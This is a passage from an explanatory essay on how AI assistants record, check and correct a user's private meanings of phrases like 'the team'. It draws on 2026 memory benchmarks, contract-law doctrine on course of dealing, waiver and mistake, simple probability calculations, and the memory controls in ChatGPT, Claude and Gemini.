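Pulipaka and colleagues also found that models applied the user's own traits to other people, with a failure rate of 45.1 percent in samples that invited this error. A user who asks for help with an announcement to her sister's team might similarly get a message addressed to her own three colleagues.

A shared account is harder, because the software has only one user on record. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) includes checks that one user can't access another's information and that identical names stay separate across projects. The second check applies directly to a user with two teams, but the first doesn't help a couple who share a login. Memora doesn't cover situations with several users.

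If both partners regularly say "the team", the history will look inconsistent, which gives a cautious assistant a reason to ask. The problem is worse if only the husband has ever used the phrase. All eleven recorded uses then refer to the same nurses, so his wife's first message to "the team" goes to them. A court would not make this mistake, because a course of dealing has to be between the same parties.

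### Tests of words

Most of this research concerns facts and preferences, not what words mean. A model that remembers that a user is vegetarian may still misunderstand what that user means by "the team". None of the benchmarks gives an error rate for private meanings. PERMA rewrites some requests in the style of real users, so that a family lunch becomes a lunch with "the whole gang", but its scores don't show how often such phrases caused errors. Two studies from late 2026 test meanings directly, though neither involves a vocabulary that a user and an assistant built up over time.

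*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) examines words that a document defines in its own way. One contract limits "Trademarks" to the names in an exhibit and requires a distributor to report misuse of the Trademarks. Without the definition, GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly thought this requirement covered a similar name that wasn't on the list. It answered correctly once it saw the definition. GPT-6 Astra also answered questions about an invented trading desk and restaurant group without seeing any definitions. It got 36.5 percent wrong when a common word had a special meaning, compared with 12.7 percent for made-up words and 4.2 percent for words in their usual sense. Common words like "team" or "final" give the model no sign that it is missing a definition, while made-up words look unfamiliar.

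A model that has the definition usually follows it. On a separate set of 1,244 questions that stated a new meaning for a word, GPT-6 Astra applied that meaning 99.8 percent of the time. Real contracts were harder, and supplying the definition fixed only about half of the errors. When software searched the contracts for relevant passages, the results included the definition only 29 to 44 percent of the time. This suggests that an assistant may be in more danger of failing to retrieve the entry for "the team" than of ignoring it, at least when the entry states the meaning plainly.

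The definitions in that study came from documents. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, tested definitions given in an instruction, which is closer to what a user might do. They told a small model, Qwen2.5-14B, to interpret one word as another, for instance "letter" as "mouse", and had it complete a sentence about a cat chasing something tiny and gray. Across 870 pairs of words, the average probability of the substitute word ("letter" in this example) rose from 0 to 59 percent. But a single later sentence that called the animal a mouse made the model prefer "mouse" again, while one that used "letter" in its ordinary sense weakened the effect without reversing it.

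If a user defines "the team" as three colleagues and later mentions that the whole team is coming to the summer party, a model might rely less on that definition. Some loss of confidence would be reasonable, since people change how they use words. But it would be a mistake if the user were using the word in two senses, as people also do. The study measured next-word choice in one small, older model, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it happens in current assistants.

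A private vocabulary that grows through use has had even less testing. *Private Etymology* (2026) proposes a record of how a user and an AI came to share particular symbols, including where each one came from. The prototype stores only the latest symbols and their times, not their meanings, and it keeps displaying a symbol after the user has withdrawn it. Nobody has yet tested the paper's main hypothesis about the effect of reusing these symbols.

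### A record that confirms itself

None of these studies tracks a wrong entry to see whether it gains false support. VitaBench 2.0 comes closest. The models' performance generally declined over each user's first ten tasks, and Chen and colleagues think that early inaccuracies in memory carried over into later tasks. But performance also declined when the models read the full history instead of using a stored memory, so the growing length of the history must explain part of the decline.

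The reasoning behind the error is clear enough without an experiment. When the assistant acts on a guess and hears nothing from the user, how much the silence should raise its confidence depends on how likely the silence was in either case:

new odds = old odds × P(silence if the guess is right) / P(silence if the guess is wrong)

If the user can't see the recipients, they will say nothing whether the guess is right or wrong. The probability of silence if the guess is right, divided by the probability of silence if it is wrong, is then 1, so eleven such messages leave a probability of 0.5 unchanged. If the names are on the screen and the user would catch a mistake four times out of five, the ratio is 1/0.2, or 5. One uncorrected message then raises the probability that the guess is right from 0.5 to 0.83, and a second raises it to 0.96, provided the user is as likely to look the second time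 as the first.

Software that only counts messages will get this probability badly wrong. After eleven messages, Laplace's rule gives 0.92 even if the user saw none of the recipients, when the probability should be 0.5. The difference can change what the assistant does. Suppose leaving people out is a loss of 3 and asking a question is a loss of 0.5, ignoring the months of silence. Based on the count, the expected loss from sending the file is about 0.23, so the assistant sends it. The correct expected loss is 1.5, so it should have asked.

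The assistant also can't find the error by checking whether it keeps reaching the same answer. Wu and Xiao put 761 questions to DeepSeek V4 Flash without the definitions, and it got 229 wrong. When they asked each question ten more times, it repeated the same wrong answer every time on 93 of those 229. Taking a majority vote left 65 percent of the errors on redefined common words uncorrected, and the model's stated confidence identified those errors no better than chance. Nothing carried over between these attempts. An assistant whose prompt already contains its earlier guess should be even less likely to arrive at a different one.

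## How outdated and mistaken meanings are corrected

An assistant that rereads its own mistaken entry has no reason to doubt it, so a correction usually has to start with the user or with new evidence. The right correction depends on why the entry is wrong. For example, if a phrase refers to a group of recipients and the user has since changed its meaning, the earlier messages still went to the right people, but if the entry was wrong from the start, all of them may have gone to the wrong people.

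### Changing a habit and discovering a mistake

Parties to a contract may change a pattern set by their own earlier dealings. Comment d to section 203 of the Restatement, which Open Casebook reproduces, compares this to departing from general usage and adds that contract law penalizes neither. A court only has to determine what the parties meant on the new occasion. A café that has meant 30 rolls by "the usual" for a year can start using the phrase for 40 without penalty, but it needs to tell the bakery, which may otherwise deliver 30.

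A user should have the same freedom. In the running example, "the team" means three colleagues, here named Ana, Ben and Chi. If the user types "send it to the team, which now includes Dev", the assistant should include Dev at once, without making the user first delete the old entry in a settings menu.

According to the same comment, repeated conduct may also show a mistake, an oversight, a modification or a waiver. In the Restatement's example of a mistake, several railroads agreed in writing to share another railroad's working expenses and taxes on a "wheelage basis". Wheelage measures how much each company uses the line by counting its engines and cars. But for several years the companies paid in proportion to the stock they owned. All but one then agreed that this had been a mistake and that future payments should depend on use. The earlier payments do not support the old method, because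 stock ownership is unrelated to any possible meaning of "wheelage".

In *Indianapolis Union Railway Company v. Baltimore And Ohio Railroad Company*, the court concluded that past practice did not stop a board of managers from changing how it divided certain expenses among the railroads. The case is weaker support for correcting mistakes, because the agreement had given the board power to set the terms on which the railroads used the line.

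The two share traders who expressly agreed to use "buy" to mean "sell" also gave a word a sense it could not ordinarily have, and the Restatement upholds their code. The railroads in the illustration had no express agreement, only their payments, which a shared mistake would explain equally well.

Suppose a user asks every month for a report to go to "everyone in Finance", and the assistant always sends it to the department's three budget managers. If Finance has 25 people, "everyone" can hardly mean three of them, so a year of such messages looks like an unnoticed error. If the user had written "the team" instead, the wording wouldn't settle the question, because a team can be three people or forty. The assistant would need other evidence, such as whether the user ever saw the recipients' names. If the recorded meaning does turn out to be mistaken, correcting it resembles rectification,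 since the record changes to match what the user meant all along.

### Letting a rule slide and taking it back

A party that waives a term chooses not to insist on it, but the term stays in the contract, whereas a modification changes the term. Under section 1-303(f) of the UCC, as the New York State Senate publishes it, a course of performance that is inconsistent with a term may be evidence of either. If the bakery has to deliver by 7 a.m. and the café has accepted deliveries at 8 for months, the café may have waived the deadline, or the two businesses may have agreed to move it.

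If the café wants its rolls at 7 again, it needs the bakery's agreement to reverse a modification, but it can withdraw a waiver for future deliveries on its own. Section 2-209(5), also published by the New York State Senate, requires that the bakery receive reasonable notice that the term will apply strictly again. The café cannot withdraw the waiver if that would be unjust because the bakery has materially changed its position in reliance on it, for example by giving up its early van.

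Users also waive their own rules. Suppose a user once said "always show me the names before sending" but has told the assistant to skip this on nine busy mornings. For the software, treating those mornings as waivers and keeping the rule in memory would be safer than concluding that the user has dropped the rule, because the user never withdrew it and it prevents a serious kind of error.

An assistant loses nothing when the user changes a meaning, but other people may have relied on the old one. Suppose the assistant has set up a recurring task that sends a status report every Friday to "the team", meaning Ana, Ben and Chi, and the user then says, "From now on, the team is everyone on the list." Those three may have planned their Monday meetings around the report. The user may also have included salary figures because only those three would read it.

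Suppose an assistant sends a report with salary figures to "the team" every Friday, and the user changes the meaning of "the team" from Ana, Ben and Chi to a group of forty people. If the software saved the three addresses, the report will still go to those three. If it saved the phrase and looks up its meaning each week, all forty people will receive the salary figures. The user may not have been thinking about the report, so the assistant should find the tasks that depend on the old meaning and ask, "The Friday report also goes to the team. Should it stay with Ana, Ben and Chi?"

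The other party must receive notice of a change. If a second assistant runs the Friday task, the user's change has no effect on it until the first assistant passes it on. According to Anthropic, when a user updates Claude's memory from a chat, the update applies to the next conversation, so a user who already has a long task running elsewhere would do well to repeat the change there.

### What to store with a meaning

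An entry that reads only "the user's team is Ana, Ben and Chi" doesn't show where it came from or when it was last true. A fuller entry might look like this:

- Phrase: "the team"
- Meaning: Ana, Ben and Chi
- Source: inferred from 11 instructions, with a link to each
- Uses in which the user saw the names: 3
- Setting: project drafts, work account
- Last confirmed by the user: 2 June
- Earlier meanings: none

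An entry's source helps a reviewer find mistakes, and the date it was last confirmed helps identify whether it is stale. The setting should keep the entry out of chats about football. Claude and ChatGPT already separate settings to some extent by giving projects their own memory. But a Claude project also uses the general memory unless the user turns this off, so it could still use a football entry saved outside the project.

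The entry records how many uses the user saw, to keep it from serving as evidence for itself. With three such uses, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 0.80 instead of 0.92.

An assistant can add to that number by stating its reading before it acts. If it writes "Sending to Ana, Ben and Chi" and waits a few seconds, the user has a chance to stop a wrong message, and the software can properly count that use. ChatGPT's "Sources" feature can show the past chat or saved memory that contributed to an answer, but it appears below the finished response. The user can still reject a restaurant recommendation at that point, but it is too late to stop an email.

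A stored meaning also needs reconfirming from time to time. Suppose the user explicitly confirmed it *t* months ago and the chance that it lapses is *k* per month. The probability that it has lapsed by now is 1 − (1 − *k*)ᵗ. If asking costs *c* and a wrong guess costs *L*, asking becomes the better choice after

*t* = ln(1 − *c*/*L*) / ln(1 − *k*)

months. With the earlier assumptions of 0.5 for a question and 3 percent a month for a lapse, this is about 23 months when a wrong guess costs 1, six months when it costs 3, and seven weeks when it costs 10. A single expiry date would therefore be too early for some instructions and too late for others. It is better to store the date of the last confirmation and have the assistant work out whether to ask when it knows what the instruction would do.

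Anthropic has a simpler kind of expiry for some organisations. If an organisation on its newer version of Claude sets a retention period that covers chats, the software deletes any memory entry, other than project memory, not updated within that period. This sensibly limits the personal data the organisation holds, but age is a poor guide to whether a meaning is right. The rule removes a correct meaning that the user rarely needs and keeps a wrong one that the software keeps updating. For a private meaning, the period should restart only when the user confirms it.

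When a meaning changes, the software should close the old entry and keep it. If Dev replaces Ben on 1 December, the record would show that "the team" meant Ana, Ben and Chi until then and Ana, Chi and Dev afterwards. The assistant could then send today's draft to the right people and still work out who received a draft in March. Both lists need to keep their dates, or a model that sees them together may pick the wrong one.

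### What users can change in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

By late 2026, users of all three assistants could read and correct at least part of what the software had stored about them. The following table is based on the companies' help pages and two hands-on reviews.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user can view | A summary, or a list of saved memories in the older version | Everything remembered, listed by topic | A summary sorted by subject |
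| How to correct it | Type a correction, highlight text in the summary, or say so in a chat | Edit the topic, or say so in a chat | Edit the summary, or type a request to change it |
| How to delete it | Delete the entry, and separately any chat, file or other source | Delete the topic | Remove it from the summary, and separately delete any chat that contains it |
| Record of earlier versions | Version history for saved memories on some plans | None described | A history of changes |

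The summaries may be incomplete. OpenAI describes ChatGPT's as a high-level view that can omit details the assistant still uses, so an entry about "the team" could affect a message without appearing in the summary. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one user objects to losing the explicit list, which they had used as "a lightweight configuration layer". Like a configuration setting, a private meaning that a user has spelled out is better kept in a fixed list than in a summary that the software keeps rewriting. Some users can still switch back to the list.

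Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) tells users that they can add details to Gemini's summary, fix inaccuracies and delete what they no longer want saved. Google officially limits the feature to American adults who pay for one of its AI plans, but Keverenge and Ellis both found it working on the web with free accounts outside the United States. Users could previously ask Gemini what it remembered, but Ellis found the answers inconsistent and sometimes incomplete.

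Deleting an entry doesn't always remove the meaning, because the software may infer it again. If a user turns ChatGPT's memory off and later back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from old chats. OpenAI therefore advises users who want to remove a saved memory completely to delete the chat it came from as well. To remove something Gemini learned from a connected app, the user has to both delete the chats that mention it and disconnect the app. Google warns that Gemini might otherwise find the information again in the remaining source. If the user corrects an email or a photo in the app, Gemini's answers may not change for days.

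Replacing the entry for a private meaning is usually better than deleting it. If the user only deletes the entry for "the team", the eleven old messages still support the old meaning, and there is no record that the user rejected it. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option reduces future references to the information, but it also leaves the source in place and doesn't give the phrase a new meaning.

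Keeping a record that something was deleted can help. Ellis told Gemini to remove the fact that she had two cats. Afterwards, it couldn't answer how many cats she had, but it still had a record that she had changed something about cats. This would annoy someone trying to delete a secret, but if a user has rejected a meaning, such a record could keep the software from drawing the same conclusion from the same messages.

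### Changes that nobody announces

These controls depend on the user noticing that an entry is wrong. Developers also want the software to detect such errors automatically. OpenAI's *Dreaming* post describes a test with questions whose right answers depend on how much time has passed. *Supersede* (2026) reports that ChatGPT scored 9.4 percent on this test in 2024, and Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports that its score rose from 52.2 percent in 2025 to 75.1 percent in 2026. Over the same year, its score for recalling facts rose from 67.9 to 82.8 percent, and its score for following preferences rose from 55.3 to 71.3 percent.

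A change in a team's membership is harder to track, because the software may have to infer it from other remarks. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of inference with 400 scenarios. In one, a user says they enjoy cycling to work every day and, months later, mentions that they have broken a leg, but never says they have stopped cycling.

Chao and colleagues call this an implicit conflict and define it by two conditions. Let *v* be something the assistant believes because of an earlier message, *m* a later message, and *K* general knowledge about the world. The conditions are that

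*m* ⊨ₖ ¬*v*,

meaning that *m* together with *K* implies that *v* is no longer true, and that no message since the earlier one has said so outright. Sometimes both messages concern the same fact, as when a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the harder cases a change in one fact undermines another, as the broken leg does with the cycling.

The researchers placed each pair of messages in a long history of unrelated chats, up to 150,000 tokens, and asked three questions about it. Adapted to the "team" example, the user might have mentioned in September that they were signing a card for Ben's last day at the company. The three questions would then be:

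- "Is Ben still on the team?"
- "Since Ben is on the team, which section should he review?"
- "Send this draft to the team."

A model passes the second question only if it rejects the false assumption. The third question, which is the most like a real instruction, contains no hint that anything has changed, so the model has to remember the card and leave Ben out.

The best model answered 55.2 percent of the questions correctly across the three types. Models often accepted the outdated assumption in a question like the second, and they could find the newer evidence without acting on it. So even if an assistant retrieves the message about the card, the draft could still go to Ben. The test included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since replaced.

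Chao and colleagues also built CUPMEM, a prototype they regard as a promising start. When new information arrives, it revises memory by looking for older entries that the information might affect, so the remark about Ben's card would lead it to the entry for "the team" months before anyone used the phrase again. *Supersede* addresses the same problem by training a model that rewrites a limited set of notes after every session and must then answer from the notes alone.

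Revising an entry early can also introduce errors, because an implied change may not have happened. In one *STALE* scenario, a user who had settled in Portland later mentions that the dry heat drove a bark scorpion indoors and into their boot. The intended conclusion is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but they could be on holiday in Arizona. The card for Ben's last day might likewise refer to another Ben. It would be better to keep the entry and mark it as doubtful, so that the assistant asks before it next sends Ben anything confidential.

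### "No, the whole team this time"

Suppose on 4 December the user attaches the notice of office closing dates and types "send it to the team". The assistant replies, "Sending to Ana, Ben and Chi", and pauses. The user types, "No, the whole team this time."

The assistant has to decide who should get the notice before deciding what to do about its memory. "The whole team" probably means the list of forty, since the notice is for every department, though it could mean the three colleagues and someone who has just joined them. The dates aren't confidential, so the assistant can send the notice to all forty and tell the user it has done so.

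Deciding what to write down is harder, because the user may be making an exception, changing the meaning of "the team" from now on, or complaining that the assistant has had it wrong all along, as in "get it right this time".

| What the user meant | The entry for "the team" | What else the assistant records or does |
|---|---|---|
| An exception | Still Ana, Ben and Chi | Notes that the closing dates went to the full list on 4 December at the user's request |
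| A change from now on | The full list from 4 December, with the old meaning kept as history | Asks about the Friday report and any other task that uses the phrase |
| A correction of an old mistake | The full list, with the old meaning marked as never right | Removes the old uses from the count and checks who missed earlier messages |

The wording suggests an exception. "This time" limits the instruction to one occasion, and by adding "whole" the user seems to accept that "the team" alone means fewer people. The correction is therefore some evidence that the old entry is right. The attachment also suggests an exception, because a notice for every department is an obvious reason to depart from the usual three recipients. If the user had written "No, the team is everyone now", the assistant would naturally have read it as a lasting change. If they had added "Why does this keep happening?",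 the assistant should have suspected an old mistake and checked the earlier messages.

Later instructions will provide more evidence. Leave aside the possibility of an old mistake, and assume a probability of 0.9 that this was an exception and 0.1 that it was a lasting change. Assume also that a user who still means three people by "the team" would want an ordinary project draft to go to everyone one time in ten, and that a user who has changed the meaning would want this 95 percent of the time. If the user again insists on the full list for the next project draft, the odds of a lasting change become

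(0.1 / 0.9) × (0.95 / 0.1) ≈ 1.06,

or a probability of 0.51. If they do so for another draft after that, it rises to 0.91. Two further corrections would therefore be enough to replace the entry, and after the first of them the assistant would have good reason to ask, "Should I use the full list from now on?"

Until then, the assistant should record an exception even if the wording leaves some doubt, because sending a draft to too few people is easier to correct than sending it to forty.

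When an assistant isn't sure whether a correction will last, it should record whichever version would do less harm if wrong. Sometimes that means not treating the correction as a one-time exception, even if it is worded as one. Suppose a user has been saying "clear out the folder" to mean permanent deletion, but now types, "No, just put them in the bin this time." If the assistant treats this as an exception, it keeps permanent deletion as the meaning of the phrase. It is safer to mark that meaning as doubtful and keep files recoverable until the user confirms it.

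A week later, the user attaches a project draft and types "send it to the team" again. The assistant replies, "Sending to Ana, Ben and Chi", and the user does not object. This is the fourth use in which the user saw the names, and it supports the view that the closing dates were an exception. The software should keep the words "this time" in its record of 4 December, because shortening the correction to "the team means the full list" would record the exception as the usual meaning.

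### When the message has already gone

Sometimes the user discovers the error only after the assistant has acted. Whether the assistant can undo the action depends largely on its earlier choices. For example, it can withdraw access to a draft it shared as a link, but not to one it sent as an attachment. An assistant with doubts about the recipients should therefore share a link rather than an attachment, even when it is confident enough to send the draft without asking.

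The assistant should stop any further harm before it investigates the cause. If the Friday report is due in an hour and uses the same entry, the assistant should pause that task first. It should then tell the user what it sent to whom and what it has undone. "The draft went to Ben at 10:14. I've withdrawn the link, but he opened it at 10:20" is much more useful than an apology for any confusion, because the user may need to phone Ben. The assistant should not send the recipients a follow-up without being asked, because the message could draw their attention to something they haven't read.

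The next job is to find other actions that relied on the same entry. How far back to look depends on which of the five errors caused the problem:

- For a stale entry, the assistant should start from the date it stopped being true. If Ben left on 1 September, the drafts sent to him in August were fine.
- For a mistaken entry, it has to check every action since the software created the entry.
- If the assistant used a correct meaning in the wrong setting, it needs to look only at instructions in that setting, such as budget drafts that went to footballers.
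- When a couple have shared an account, it has to establish who typed each instruction, and it may have to ask them.
- With a self-confirming entry, the messages whose recipients the user never saw come first.

Suppose the assistant has sent Ben three drafts and twelve Friday reports since he left. It should first check the message that would do the most damage, such as a report with salary figures, and find out whether the company had closed his account before it arrived. If it had, Ben may never have received any of the drafts or reports.

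A search like this is possible only if the log of each action shows which version of the entry the assistant used. Current products provide only part of that record. ChatGPT's Sources can show what contributed to a response, but OpenAI warns that it may not show every factor. On Anthropic's Enterprise plans, the audit log records when an owner turns memory on or off for the organisation but not when an individual member edits an entry. A reviewer may therefore not be able to tell from that log what "the team" meant on the day the assistant sent the draft. It is better to search before deleting the faulty entry, because afterwards there may be nothing to compare the old messages with. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, but it does so for safety and debugging.

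Copies of the entry also need correcting. The software may have used the entry to write others, such as "Ben reviews the budget", or passed its contents to a second assistant. Claude also has an experimental feature that lets users export their memory as a backup or to move it to another AI service. If the user moved theirs to another service in October, that service will still list Ben on the team until someone corrects it there.
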